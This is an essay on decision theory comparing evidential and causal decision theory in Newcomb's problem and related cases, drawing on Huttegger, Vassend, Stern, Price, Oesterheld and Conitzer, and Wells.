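Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, thinks the agent in this model stops too early. Its act is still correlated with the box's contents when it reaches indifference, so it could learn more by reflecting on its own attitudes. In Huttegger's model, the credences P(full | one-boxing) and P(full | two-boxing) are separate quantities that move towards each other as long as they differ. He calls the set of states in which they are equal the *Eells-Jeffrey manifold*, and deliberation stays in this set once it reaches it.

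An agent that begins with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 may therefore favour one-boxing at first and switch to two-boxing later. Suppose each period of reflection halves the gap between the credences. After nine periods the gap is about 0.0016 and one-boxing still has the higher expected utility, but after ten it is about 0.0008 and two-boxing does. From then on the agent becomes steadily more confident that it will take both boxes. Huttegger shows that this happens from practically any starting point and doesn't depend on the exact speeds. His two constraints don't determine what the agent finally believes about the money, but with one natural addition to the model, it ends up certain that the box is empty whichever act it takes.

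The guarantee depends on Newcomb's payoffs as well as on the model. Once the act gives no evidence about what is in the box, two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the agent believes about the contents. Khan applies the model to a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1. If q is the agent's final credence that Death is in Aleppo, staying is worth 10q and fleeing is worth 9 − 10q. The agent should stay if q is above 0.45 and flee if it is below. Its choice therefore depends on where its credences meet, and Khan finds that the model gives no firm answer without further, more questionable assumptions about the path they take.

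Even in Newcomb's problem, the model does not explain why the correlation should vanish. It assumes a steady movement towards independence, which Huttegger acknowledges deliberation won't always produce. In his account, an agent acts *with integrity* if its choice depends only on its credences, its utilities and a decision rule that it regards as correct. EDT and CDT agree when the agent knows all of these and believes it acts with integrity, because its act then gives it no new evidence. The two theories can still conflict when the agent thinks that something else influences its choices and that the predictor knows about it.

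The agent will two-box once its self-knowledge brings the gap below the threshold, even if some correlation remains. When the boxes hold 5 and 10, the threshold is 0.5, so halving a correlation of 0.8 would be enough. At the usual stakes the threshold is 0.001, so self-knowledge has to remove all but one part in 800 of that correlation. EDT would then still one-box if the predictor could guess what the agent's self-knowledge leaves open with just 50.1 percent accuracy.

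Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge can't face a Newcomb problem, but thought that decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational. Such an agent may be unable to tell how strong its desires are before it acts. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT also makes demands that ordinary agents can't meet, such as weighing every relevant causal relationship. This is a fair way to compare theories, but it is less help to an agent that has a record and wants to know what to do, because that agent can't assume its self-knowledge is complete and has to find out whether it is.

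### A predictor that tracks the final choice

The tickle defence needs a predictor whose information the agent can obtain by introspection. An accurate act predictor forecasts the final choice, including any last-minute change of mind. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes the predictor's ability to guess the action as creating an "information link" between the act and the hidden state. If that link remains after the agent has taken account of all its beliefs and desires, then

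P(full | one-boxing & T) > P(full | two-boxing & T)

and T doesn't screen off the act. A defender who insists that it must has replaced the predictor in the story with one that reads inclinations.

Leslie's narrator, who often decided at the last moment and as randomly as he could, had good evidence of such a link. An agent can collect similar evidence by tossing a coin to decide in some rounds. Its beliefs and desires before the toss don't indicate how the coin will land. If the forecast matches its act in 18 or more of 20 such rounds, something other than its inclinations must account for this, since luck would produce that many matches only about once in 5,000 sets of 20 rounds.

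The defender can reply that the agent still has a relevant mental state after the coin lands, its intention to follow the coin. Jeffrey's idea that agents should evaluate their options in light of their final decision suggests a similar reply. Suppose the predictor forecasts decisions and not bodily movements. An agent that decided to take one box, but whose hand slipped and grabbed both, would get $1,001,000. Among rounds with the same decision, the content of the box doesn't depend on the movement, so the decision screens off the movement.

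But the agent cannot profit from this on purpose. To take both boxes deliberately, it has to decide to take both, and the predictor would probably have foreseen that decision. While the agent is still choosing between decisions, the full gap of 0.8 applies, and EDT recommends deciding on one box. The choice between policies had the same structure. A tickle defence that conditions on the final decision cannot guide that decision, because it applies only after the agent has decided.

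Huttegger says that an agent in this position sees itself partly as an outside observer would, because its reasons don't fully account for what it does. He finds the position uncomfortable but not irrational. He compares his view with Frank Ramsey's thesis that a person's present choice is never, for that person at that moment, a sign of anything in the past. If Ramsey is right, EDT should always recommend two-boxing, however good the record of forecasts. Huttegger's claim is weaker and more plausible for an agent with a record. If the agent deliberated fully before every round, and one-boxing was still correlated with full boxes, it has direct evidence that its act reveals something its deliberation did not.

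### Can evidential decision theory be neutral about how to infer the probabilities?

EDT gives different advice depending on whether the agent conditions on its policy, its inclination or its final decision. An evidentialist might reply that EDT only requires agents to use conditional credences, and that where those credences come from is outside the theory's scope. Vassend (2022) argues in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (*Ergo*) that EDT can't be neutral in this way.

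Vassend works with a version of CDT that uses *interventions*. To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. Causal theorists write this as do(A). In Fisher's smoking example, making someone smoke by intervention wouldn't change that person's risk of cancer. An evidentialist who could adopt any credences at all could simply stipulate that

Q(cancer | smoking) = P(cancer | do(smoking))

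and do the same for not smoking. Q is a perfectly good probability distribution, and with it EDT recommends smoking, without any need for tickles. The difference between the two theories would disappear. Vassend concludes that evidentialists must say which conditional credences the evidence supports.

He then argues that they will sometimes be unable to supply the right ones. Suppose a computer freezes about once every three weeks, and its owner knows nothing about repairs. She should leave it alone, for two reasons:

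1. Leaving it alone won't change the chance that it works properly next week.
2. Trying to repair it will lower that chance.

Vassend argues that EDT can't represent both the claim that leaving the computer alone has no effect on whether it will work and the claim that trying to repair it makes it less likely to work. For an evidentialist, the first naturally means that the owner's credence that the computer will work, given that she leaves it alone, equals her unconditional credence. The second naturally means that her credence given an attempted repair is lower than her unconditional credence. But her unconditional credence has to be an average of the two conditional credences, weighted by how likely she is to do each, so it can't equal one if the other is lower. CDT with interventions avoids this problem because leaving the computer alone is by definition an act that changes nothing in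 the causal system.

The proof has a gap, because the average falls below the higher number only if an attempted repair has positive probability. If the owner is certain to leave the computer alone, the lower number has zero weight and both claims can be true. Vassend wants the argument to cover agents who assign no probabilities to their own acts, and requires only that their credences be consistent with some assignment. An assignment that gives leaving the computer alone a probability of 1 meets this requirement. The contradiction therefore arises only for an owner who thinks she might try a repair. That probably includes most people who are still deciding, but the result is narrower than the one Vassend states.

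An evidentialist can also give up the first claim, as Vassend states it, and still give the owner everything she needs. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she will try to repair the computer, and a 1/3 chance that it would work if she did. Her overall credence that it will work is about 0.63, but her credence if she leaves it alone is still 2/3, so leaving it alone is still the better act. Vassend replies that her unconditional credence no longer matches the observed frequency of 2/3, and that it is strange for her beliefs about a computer to depend on what she thinks she will do. But that frequency comes from weeks in which nobody tried to repair the computer, so it was always conditional on leaving it alone, and her credence conditional on that act is also 2/3.

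The number of full boxes in the agent's record also depends on how often it one-boxes. Over 100 rounds against an act predictor with 90 percent accuracy, an agent that one-boxes and two-boxes equally often finds about 50 full boxes, while one that one-boxes 90 times finds about 82. Neither total gives a frequency of full boxes that is independent of the agent's choices, so the agent has no such frequency on which to base an unconditional credence.

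Vassend's more general demand, that evidentialists say which credences are legitimate, is harder to meet. Consider a drug that doctors give mainly to the sickest patients:

| | Patients given the drug | Deaths | Patients not given it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 180 | 72 | 20 | 12 |
| Mild cases | 20 | 1 | 180 | 18 |
| All cases | 200 | 73 | 200 | 30 |

The death rate is 36.5 percent with the drug and 15 percent without it, although the drug reduces deaths in both groups. A patient who knows how severe his case is can use the matching row. A patient who doesn't know, and thinks he is equally likely to be in either group, can still avoid the mistake. He knows that doctors gave the drug to the patients in the table because they thought them very ill. If he is choosing by reading the table, his taking the drug isn't evidence that he is very ill, so his credence that he will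 die should be 22.5 percent with the drug and 35 percent without it. He has conditioned only on what he knows, including how the figures came about.

Vassend could object that this is really causal reasoning. It does use a causal belief about why the earlier patients got the drug, but EDT allows agents to have causal beliefs and to treat them as evidence. The theory would be empty if agents could adopt any credences whatever, but a simple requirement rules that out. The agent's credence in a full box given an act should be the one it would bet on after doing the act and before opening the box. Suppose an agent facing a 90 percent act predictor stipulates that the box has a 50 percent chance of being full whether it takes one box or both. It will then accept even bets on a full box after taking both boxes, and lose about nine in ten of them. Stalnaker's two-boxer would refuse those bets because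 he expects no million after taking both boxes, but he doesn't use that expectation when choosing how many boxes to take.

This requirement keeps the theories distinct, but bets can correct an agent's credences only for kinds of choice it has made. The first time an agent chooses because of its record, it has no earlier bets on that kind of choice to learn from. It has to judge what connected its past choices with the contents of the boxes, and whether that connection still holds when it chooses for this new reason. Vassend is right that an evidentialist can't make this judgement without causal beliefs. But an evidentialist and a causal decision theorist who share those beliefs can still disagree about what to choose.

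## What does causal decision theory make of the same record?

An agent that follows CDT also learns from its record. It uses what it found in past boxes to update q, its probability that the next one is full. A rise in q from 0.1 to 0.9 adds $800,000 to the value of each act, but two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead.

These values affect other decisions. Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time and the agent knows it will two-box. Its q, based on its record, is then 0.1, so it should pay up to $101,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that before the predictor examines the agent, CDT recommends committing to one-boxing, even if the agent has to pay to do so. Here a binding commitment is worth up to $799,000, the difference between the two average payoffs in the record. Once the predictor has finished, the same agent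 would pay up to $1,000 to escape the commitment.

All this assumes that the choice doesn't fill the box. If the agent has doubts about that, the record can change its choice as well. Let c be its credence that the choice does fill the box, with a 90 percent chance of a million after one-boxing and a 10 percent chance after two-boxing. By Lewis's formula,

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = c × $800,000 − $1,000

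One-boxing has the higher expected value when c is above 0.00125, or 1 in 800. A CDT agent with this record will therefore take one box unless it is almost certain that its choice has no influence.

### How could the agent learn that its choice does not fill the box?

Usually it relies on timing. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) describes an assumption that causal decision theorists commonly make: if a free decision had gone differently, everything outside its future would still have been the same. An agent that watches someone seal the box an hour before it chooses can then set

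P(the box would be full if I one-boxed) = P(full)

and do the same for two-boxing. But the agent brings this assumption to the record and doesn't get it from there. Someone who believed that choices reach back in time and fill boxes would expect the same 45 and 5 full boxes.

A causalist may therefore act differently in two situations that look the same. In the dialogue *newcomb university*, a causalist called Causey has been sticking his fingers into devices that look and behave just like electrical outlets. When he learns that the ones upstairs are ordinary outlets, he resolves to keep his fingers out of those. He has observed the same things on both floors, and only his beliefs about causes differ.

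Scientists deal with this problem by running experiments. Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*. People who take a certain substance get a disease less often, but perhaps only because they care about their health and exercise more. In a controlled trial, the researchers decide who takes the substance and who takes a placebo, so taking it is no longer evidence that a person cares about their health. If exercise explained the lower rate of disease, the correlation should disappear.

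The researchers' decision is an intervention, and an agent can try the same thing on itself by tossing a coin before each round, one-boxing on heads and two-boxing on tails. The results depend on whether the predictor can foresee the coin:

| What decides the agent's act | Full boxes after one-boxing | Full boxes after two-boxing | Learned correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, in its usual way | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.8 |
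| A coin the predictor cannot foresee | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0 |
| A coin the predictor can foresee | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.8 |

If the predictor cannot foresee the coin, the correlation vanishes. Such an even result would almost never occur if choosing affected the box as strongly as the first row suggests, so the agent can reject that hypothesis. A weak influence is harder to rule out. An influence of just 0.001 would justify one-boxing, but the standard error of the difference is 0.1, and the agent would need about two million trials of each act to detect an influence that small. To rule it out, the agent still has to rely on its general belief that sealed boxes don't change, though the trial removes the main reason to doubt that belief.

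Causalists and evidentialists apply this trial differently once the agent goes back to choosing in its usual way. A causalist thinks the coin rounds show how taking one box affects the contents. That effect is presumably the same however the agent comes to choose, so the causalist recommends two-boxing. An evidentialist puts the coin rounds in a separate reference class. On this view, they show that an act chosen by coin is no evidence about the box, but the first row still describes the agent's ordinary choices.

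### When the predictor foresees the coin

The causalist can argue that the coin in the last row of the table was not a proper intervention, although a researcher who saw the same results in a drug trial would normally conclude that the drug works. An intervention must be independent of everything the act doesn't affect, and a coin that the predictor foresees is not independent of the forecast. The same problem would arise in a drug trial if the recruiter saw the list of random assignments and saved the healthiest volunteers for the places where the drug was due. The list would still be random, but the patients on the drug would do better even if it were useless.

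On this reply, if the predictor works out how the coin will land from the way the agent tosses it, the agent needs a better source of randomness, such as radioactive decay. If the correlation disappears when the agent switches, the causalist was right about the coin.

The reply is weaker if the correlation survives every device the agent tries. The causalist can still insist that the choice comes too late to affect the forecast, or can accept that it somehow does, in which case CDT itself recommends one-boxing. Even an agent that gives backward influence a credence of just 1 percent will find one-boxing better by $7,000. To go on two-boxing, it must remain more than 99.87 percent sure that there is no such influence, however many devices have failed to break the correlation. A causalist might well be that sure, but the confidence would have to come from physics or metaphysics, since nothing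 in the record supports it.

### Is an ordinary choice an intervention?

Most choices don't involve a coin, but Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that a deliberate choice can be an intervention too. On their view, everyone should use the EDT formula, so causalists and evidentialists agree about what is rational and disagree only about how choices come about. The causalist conditions on an *intervention* to one-box and uses the table's row for the unforeseen coin, while the evidentialist conditions on one-boxing as an ordinary event and uses the first row.

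Schwarz objects that there may be no interventions. Suppose the agent's brain state completely determines its choice, and the predictor makes mistakes only because its scan is imperfect. Then nothing independent of that brain state ever moves the agent's hand, but the agent still has a choice to make, as a robot does. Even if there are interventions, they can be a strange basis for evaluating a deliberate choice. For example, random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles might occasionally make it grab a single box. These would satisfy the technical definition of an intervention, but the agent doesn't control them.

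A further objection, which Schwarz takes from a 2017 paper by Reuben Stern, matters most to an agent still learning. Suppose the agent is certain that its interventions don't affect the box, but thinks two accounts of the chances are equally likely. In one, it has a 0.9 chance of intervening to one-box, and the box has a 0.9 chance of being full. In the other, both chances are 0.1. The two events are independent in each account, but intervening to one-box is evidence for the first account. The agent's credence in a full box is therefore 0.82 if it intervenes to one-box and 0.18 if it intervenes to two-box, by the same calculation as for the agent that had forgotten its own policy. The EDT formula then recommends one-boxing, even though the agent conditioned only on interventions that it believes don't affect the box.

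Stern's remedy is to evaluate each act separately under each causal account, then average the results using the agent's present credences in the accounts:

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × Σ_O P(O | do(A) & K) × u(O)

K is a causal account and O is an outcome. Both accounts now have weight 0.5 whichever act the agent considers. The box therefore has a 0.5 chance of being full either way, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. Schwarz adds that the interventions are now unnecessary. If each K specifies what is already in the box, the act gives no further evidence about the contents, so the agent can condition on the ordinary act instead of an intervention. The result is essentially the theory that Lewis and Skyrms proposed in the early 1980s, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses.

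The formula shows how a CDT agent can learn from its past choices without treating its present one as evidence. All its past choices and their outcomes can affect P(K), but the choice it is considering cannot until it has been made and added to the record.

Other causalists treat the independence of the choice as a useful pretence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hitchcock holds that agents should pretend their acts are free of causal influence. James Joyce argues that an agent who regards herself as free need not base her beliefs about her own acts on earlier evidence. A pretence doesn't require real interventions, so it avoids Schwarz's first objection. But an agent with 100 rounds of successful forecasts may wonder why it should pretend that its choice has no foreseeable causes. The causalist answers that the pretence isolates the choice's effects and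 isn't meant to help the agent predict anything.

### Correlations that come from selecting the evidence

Even an intervention can be evidence about something it doesn't affect if the agent already knows how things will turn out. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern describes a burglar who will pick one of 1,000 houses at random, breaking down the door if necessary. Your crystal ball shows that your own front door will be broken tomorrow morning. If you leave the door alone, the burglar is probably coming. If you kick it down yourself, that explains the damage, and the chance of a burglary is only 1 in 1,000. Kicking the door is therefore strong evidence that the burglar will pick another house, even though it has no influence on that choice.

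To get the causalist answer, which is to spare your foot by not kicking the door, Stern changes how the agent uses the crystal ball. The agent should update as if something from outside were going to break the door, whatever the burglar and the agent do. Kicking is then no evidence about the burglary. Stern doesn't claim that not kicking is the right choice, only that a causal theory ought to recommend it.

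The trouble arises because the broken door is a common effect of the kick and the burglary. Two unrelated causes can become correlated once someone knows about their common effect. In Stern's simpler example, a woman with food poisoning learns that her lunch was fine, which gives her reason to suspect her dinner.

An agent's selective memory can also create such a correlation. Suppose a coin toss fills half the boxes, whatever the agent chooses. The agent takes each act 50 times but forgets every round in which it won nothing. It will remember 25 rounds of one-boxing, all with a full box, and 50 rounds of two-boxing, 25 of them with a full box. The learned correlation is 0.5, although the choice is neither a cause nor a sign of a full box. Choosing by an unpredictable coin toss wouldn't remove the correlation, because the agent forgets the rounds after it has chosen.

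### Could the correlation itself be a causal connection?

In the case of the foreseen coin, the causalist had to deny an influence that seemed to pass every test. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) proposes a different account of influence: B causally depends on A just when an expert agent deciding whether to bring about A would give B a different probability conditional on A than unconditionally. On this account, if an agent who reasons well would treat one-boxing as evidence that the box is full, then the content of the box causally depends on the choice, and CDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing.

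Price models this on Lewis's account of chance. Lewis thought that knowing an event's chance should normally fix one's credence in it, but not when one has direct information about the outcome. If you know that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses, keeping a credence of one half in heads on each toss would be a mistake.

Price uses this exception against Lewis's decision theory. Someone offers you $100 if you bet on heads and the coin lands heads, or $50 if you bet on tails and it lands tails. The coin is fair, but a reliable source with a crystal ball tells you that it lands tails about 99 percent of the time when you bet. Betting on heads is then worth about $1, and betting on tails about $49.50. Lewis's view of credence supports tails. Now suppose you may also decline to bet. The information is now conditional on one of your acts, and Lewis's CDT excludes that kind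 of evidence, so the theory seems to recommend heads. It is hard to see why being allowed to refuse a free bet should change which bet is better.

Price then considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the opaque box will contain the million only if a fair coin, tossed at midnight, lands tails. The crystal ball shows tails in 99 percent of the games in which people one-box and heads in 99 percent of those in which they two-box. EDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000.

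Causalists have a reply here that they lack for the simple bet. Joyce argues that a one-boxer who finds the million must admit that she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes. In the simple bet, someone who wins on tails would not have won more by betting on heads. Price answers that evidentialists should not have conceded Joyce's claim, because if the content of the opaque box depends on the choice, a one-boxer who had taken both boxes would probably have found it empty.

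Price relies on a version of the tickle defence, so he thinks a smoker who reasons properly won't treat his choice as evidence about his genes. His view therefore doesn't commit him to saying that people can get rid of a bad gene by giving up smoking.

Other philosophers have resisted the proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Adam Bales and J. Dmitri Gallow think CDT can handle foreknowledge without it. Stern says that few causal decision theorists, if any, accept that causal dependence is subjective. The earlier example of the predictor that reads morning inclinations shows why they might object. With that predictor, an act is evidence about the box only for an agent that doesn't know its own inclination. On the proposal, the act would therefore influence the box only while the agent lacks this self-knowledge, which seems odd.

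Price denies that his view makes causation relative to each agent without restriction. As a fallback, he says that anyone who prefers an objective notion of causation can keep it, but should then accept that rational choice follows the evidence when the two diverge. Causalists reject that claim, and redefining "cause" gives them no new reason to accept it. The argument about the bets is a stronger challenge to them because it starts from something Lewis believed.

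### Do causalists bet against their own probabilities?

In *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?*, Oesterheld asks what causalists believe after they have chosen but before they see what is in the box. If they accept that a full box is only 10 percent likely given two-boxing, they should bet at those odds once they have chosen both boxes. Oesterheld suspects that some wouldn't, because they don't really believe the probabilities in the story.

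He gives the example of visiting the doctor. People who go to the doctor are more likely to be ill than people who stay at home, but staying at home to avoid the bad news would be absurd. A patient who says that the correlation holds for her, even given everything she knows, ought to become more worried when she sits down in the waiting room, and to accept bets accordingly. Most people wouldn't. Their intuition that she should go may come from believing that the statistic doesn't apply to her, in which case the intuition isn't evidence for CDT.

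Side bets would expose a causalist of this kind, just as they would expose an agent that stipulated its credences. One commenter on Oesterheld's post says that people who would be no more confident that the million is there after one-boxing than after two-boxing are not really considering Newcomb's problem, and should take both boxes.

The best causalist answer is to accept the side bets at the odds in the record, without trying to outpredict anybody. After two-boxing, the agent will bet nine to one that the opaque box is empty, as Stalnaker's two-boxer would. It uses P(full | two-boxing) to predict its winnings and P(full) to compare its options. Another commenter points out that the probability of a state given an act generally differs from its probability given an intervention, and that causal inference exists to study the difference.

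This answers the challenge, but it also means that CDT's "expected utility" can differ from what the agent will expect to receive once it has acted. In Newcomb's problem, at least by the causalist's reckoning, the agent loses no money through this difference that it could have gained by changing its mind after the forecast. The difference matters more when the agent can refuse to play.

### Buying boxes at a loss

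In the Oesterheld and Conitzer case, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. The buyer cannot randomise in any way that the seller can't foresee.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that she predicted a purchase of box 1 or box 2, and p₀ its credence that she predicted no purchase. Then

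P($3 in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P($3 in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. That box has an expected content of at least $1.50, and CDT expects a gain of at least $0.50 from buying it. But whichever box the buyer takes contains $3 only 25 percent of the time. The average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT recommends buying nothing.

A longer record needn't help the CDT buyer. Suppose it buys each box 40 times and can look into both boxes after each purchase, and the seller never predicts that it will buy nothing. Box 1 typically contains $3 in 10 of the 40 rounds in which the buyer took it and in 30 of the other 40, so it is full in 40 of the 80 rounds. The same is true of box 2. A buyer that uses these overall frequencies will correctly conclude that each box is full half the time. It will expect to gain $40 in total from the 80 purchases,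 but it will lose $20. More rounds will only make it more confident that each box is full half the time. An agent that follows the law of effect would stop buying, because buying has lost it an average of 25 cents a round.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a case in which the buyer is sure to lose money. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that it will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday it treats that purchase like any other future event, so it expects to lose $0.25 and pays the $0.20. It could have kept its money by refusing both offers. Arif Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* describes a related case, in which CDT recommends turning down a free $1,000 that comes with a five-minute wait before choosing between two boxes.

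The seller only needs to predict the buyer slightly better than chance. If she is right 51 percent of the time, she can put $2.02 in the box she predicts the buyer won't take. CDT then values at least one box at $1.01 or more, but the box the buyer takes is worth just under 99 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that forecasts its opponents' moves from past play. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 percent more often than it lost.

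Schwarz replies in *More troublesome sequential choices* that the argument applies CDT to the wrong credences. The buyer should use the credences it has at the moment of choice. As it leans towards box 1, it becomes more confident that box 1 is empty and that box 2 is the better buy, and the reverse happens when it leans towards box 2. Deciding to buy nothing is also unstable, because both boxes are then probably full. The buyer should therefore remain undecided. If something the seller can't foresee eventually settles the choice, the buyer finds $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average, which is more than the evidentialist gets by buying nothing.

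If the seller can foresee how the indecision ends, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, though he could also understand someone saying that there is no rational advice to give. This is less satisfying than his first answer. In the original case, the buyer has no way to randomise unpredictably, and the rule that makes every option unstable doesn't imply that buying nothing is better. Giving the buyer a coin doesn't fully solve the problem either. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who can tell when the buyer is choosing at random and then empties both boxes.

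There is a separate reply to the Monday offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many decision theorists apply the rule of maximising utility only to choices an agent directly controls, and on Monday the buyer doesn't control what it will do on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that some conflicts between earlier and later choices are harmless, and that EDT has them too. But nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to change what the buyer can influence, and the buyer loses money on the single sale even without a Monday offer.

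They also suggest a way to repair CDT. The buyer could use a range of probabilities instead of one, including some on which box 1 is probably empty and some on which box 2 is, and judge each option by its worst case. It would then buy nothing, but it would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, since two-boxing is $1,000 better at every value of q. However, a learner's range usually narrows as its record grows. If 80 rounds convince the buyer that each box is full half the time, its worst case for buying becomes an expected gain of 50 cents, and it starts buying again. To avoid this, it has to remember that the boxes it actually bought were full only a quarter of the time, and treat that frequency as one possible probability for the box it is about to choose.

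## Does earning more over many rounds show which choice is rational?

One-boxers usually end up far richer than two-boxers, and many evidentialists think this shows that one-boxing is rational. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after a taunt Lewis heard from one-boxers. An agent that has averaged $900,000 by one-boxing and $101,000 by two-boxing could make the same argument from its own results.

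Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, takes a careful statement of the argument from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.

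Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

### What does a long record add?

Luck is less likely to decide who earns more over many rounds than in one. Against a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, a two-boxer has a 19 percent chance of winning more than a one-boxer in a single round. Over ten rounds, the chance falls to about 7 in a million if the predictor's mistakes are independent. The one-boxer in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue about two game-show contestants, appeals to the long run for this reason.

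Causalists already accept that one-boxers earn more. Wells points out that anyone justified in believing the description of Newcomb's problem is also justified in believing, without testing it, that one-boxers end up richer. An agent that has only its own record does need the payoffs to discover that it is in such a game. Once it knows this, more rounds will not help it choose between causal and evidential decision theory.

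Wells also objects to stating the argument in terms of expected returns. The expected return on an act is V(A), the quantity that EDT maximises, so the argument assumes its conclusion if one of its premises is that rational agents maximise expected return. He restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation: EDT's followers are richer on average, and the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice. A causalist can then explain the difference in wealth another way.

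### Riches for the irrational

Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. No million was available when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational." He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the choice doesn't cause the reward.

The 100-round record looks different when the agent sorts it by what was in the box:

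| | Rounds of one-boxing | Payoff | Rounds of two-boxing | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box full | 45 | $1,000,000 | 5 | $1,001,000 |
| Box empty | 5 | $0 | 45 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each row. One-boxing has the higher average only because most one-boxing rounds are in the top row. An evidentialist will answer that the agent can't see which row it is in when it chooses, and that one-boxing is a sign of being in the top row.

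The two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue proposes a fairer comparison of what each act would earn in the same long run, with the same mix of full and empty boxes. In a two-boxer's long run, where 10 percent of the boxes are full, two-boxing averages $101,000 and one-boxing would average $100,000.

This proposal has trouble with another game, in which $100 lies behind whichever of two doors the predictor expects the player not to choose. If the predictor is right 80 percent of the time, a player who always chooses the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 in the same long run by choosing white. A player who always chooses white would likewise have done better with black, so the proposal makes both choices irrational. The two-boxer then compares strategies that mix the two choices. She eventually concludes that the wealth an agent creates, rather than the wealth it ends up with, is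 a sign of rationality.

Lewis wanted a case that would embarrass one-boxers in the same way, but argued that none could exist. Suppose a predictor announces that it will fill the box only for people it expects to choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. If that means two-boxing, then two-boxing is strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it and it isn't irrational. The same goes for one-boxing. EDT can't be indifferent either, because the predictor would then never leave a million, and two-boxing would be better by $1,000. Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff, and Bales (2018) also argues in *Richness and Rationality* that the argument from wealth does not resolve it.

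### Bluecomb

Wells develops Lewis's reply with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but yesterday a reliable observer looked at the agent's eyes and put the million in the opaque box only if they seemed blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, one-boxes every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000, while Green, who has green eyes, two-boxes every month and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is richer but wastes $1,000 a month by not taking both boxes, while Green could not have done better by choosing differently.

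If one-boxers in Bluecomb tend to have blue eyes, a theory that recommends one-boxing there will have rich followers. They are rich because of their eyes, even though the advice was bad. Wells says the same about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor looks for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have, they are rich because of that property.

However, EDT isn't the theory that gives the bad advice. An agent in Bluecomb knows its own eye colour, and this knowledge screens off its choice from the contents of the box. Blue expects a full box whatever she chooses, so under EDT she should take both boxes. One-boxing would be evidence of blue eyes only to someone who didn't already know the agent's eye colour.

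A player could also tell the two games apart from a record of her own rounds. Blue's eyes stay blue, so if she tried both acts, she would find the box full about equally often after each. The correlation appears only in the pooled results of people with different eye colors. In Newcomb's problem, a single player finds that the contents of the box vary with her own choices from round to round.

Bluecomb therefore shows that being richer doesn't imply being more rational, but evidentialists can defend a narrower inference. The one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue compares only people who have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. This rules out comparing Blue with Green, whose evidence differs, but two players of Newcomb's problem can have the same evidence. A causalist will say that the neural property gives those players unequal opportunities whether or not they know about it.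 If so, an agent whose brain state changes from day to day would have had better opportunities on some days than on others, and its record would show only that it one-boxed on the good days.

### A fair game in which EDT earns less

To test the theories under equal opportunity, Wells lets a fair coin decide what everyone gets. A box contains a $6,000 cheque if the coin landed heads and a $4,000 invoice if it landed tails. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy, and then sets a light:

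- If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects the agent to buy, the light is off.
- Otherwise another coin toss decides.

The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking.

Suppose that the predictor is never wrong, and that an agent looks at the light every time, buying the box in 100 rounds and taking it for free in 100. Its average results should be close to these:

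| | Light on | Light off | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | $3,000 (25 rounds) | −$3,667 (75 rounds) | −$2,000 |
| Taking it for free | $2,667 (75 rounds) | −$4,000 (25 rounds) | $1,000 |

EDT recommends buying the box whether the light is on or off. When it is on, for example, buying guarantees a cheque, because the light is always off when the predictor expects the agent to buy and the box holds the invoice. Before the agent looks at the light, though, EDT prefers taking the box for free. Eva, who follows EDT and knows it, foresees that she will buy the box if she looks, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking. She then takes the box for free, but after the fee she loses $1,000 a month on average. Casey, who follows CDT, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, so she never pays the fee and gains $1,000 a month.

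Unequal opportunities don't explain the difference in the players' earnings, because the same fair coin determines what goes in both players' boxes before the predictor acts. Wells concludes that Eva is poorer because EDT's recommendations are bad.

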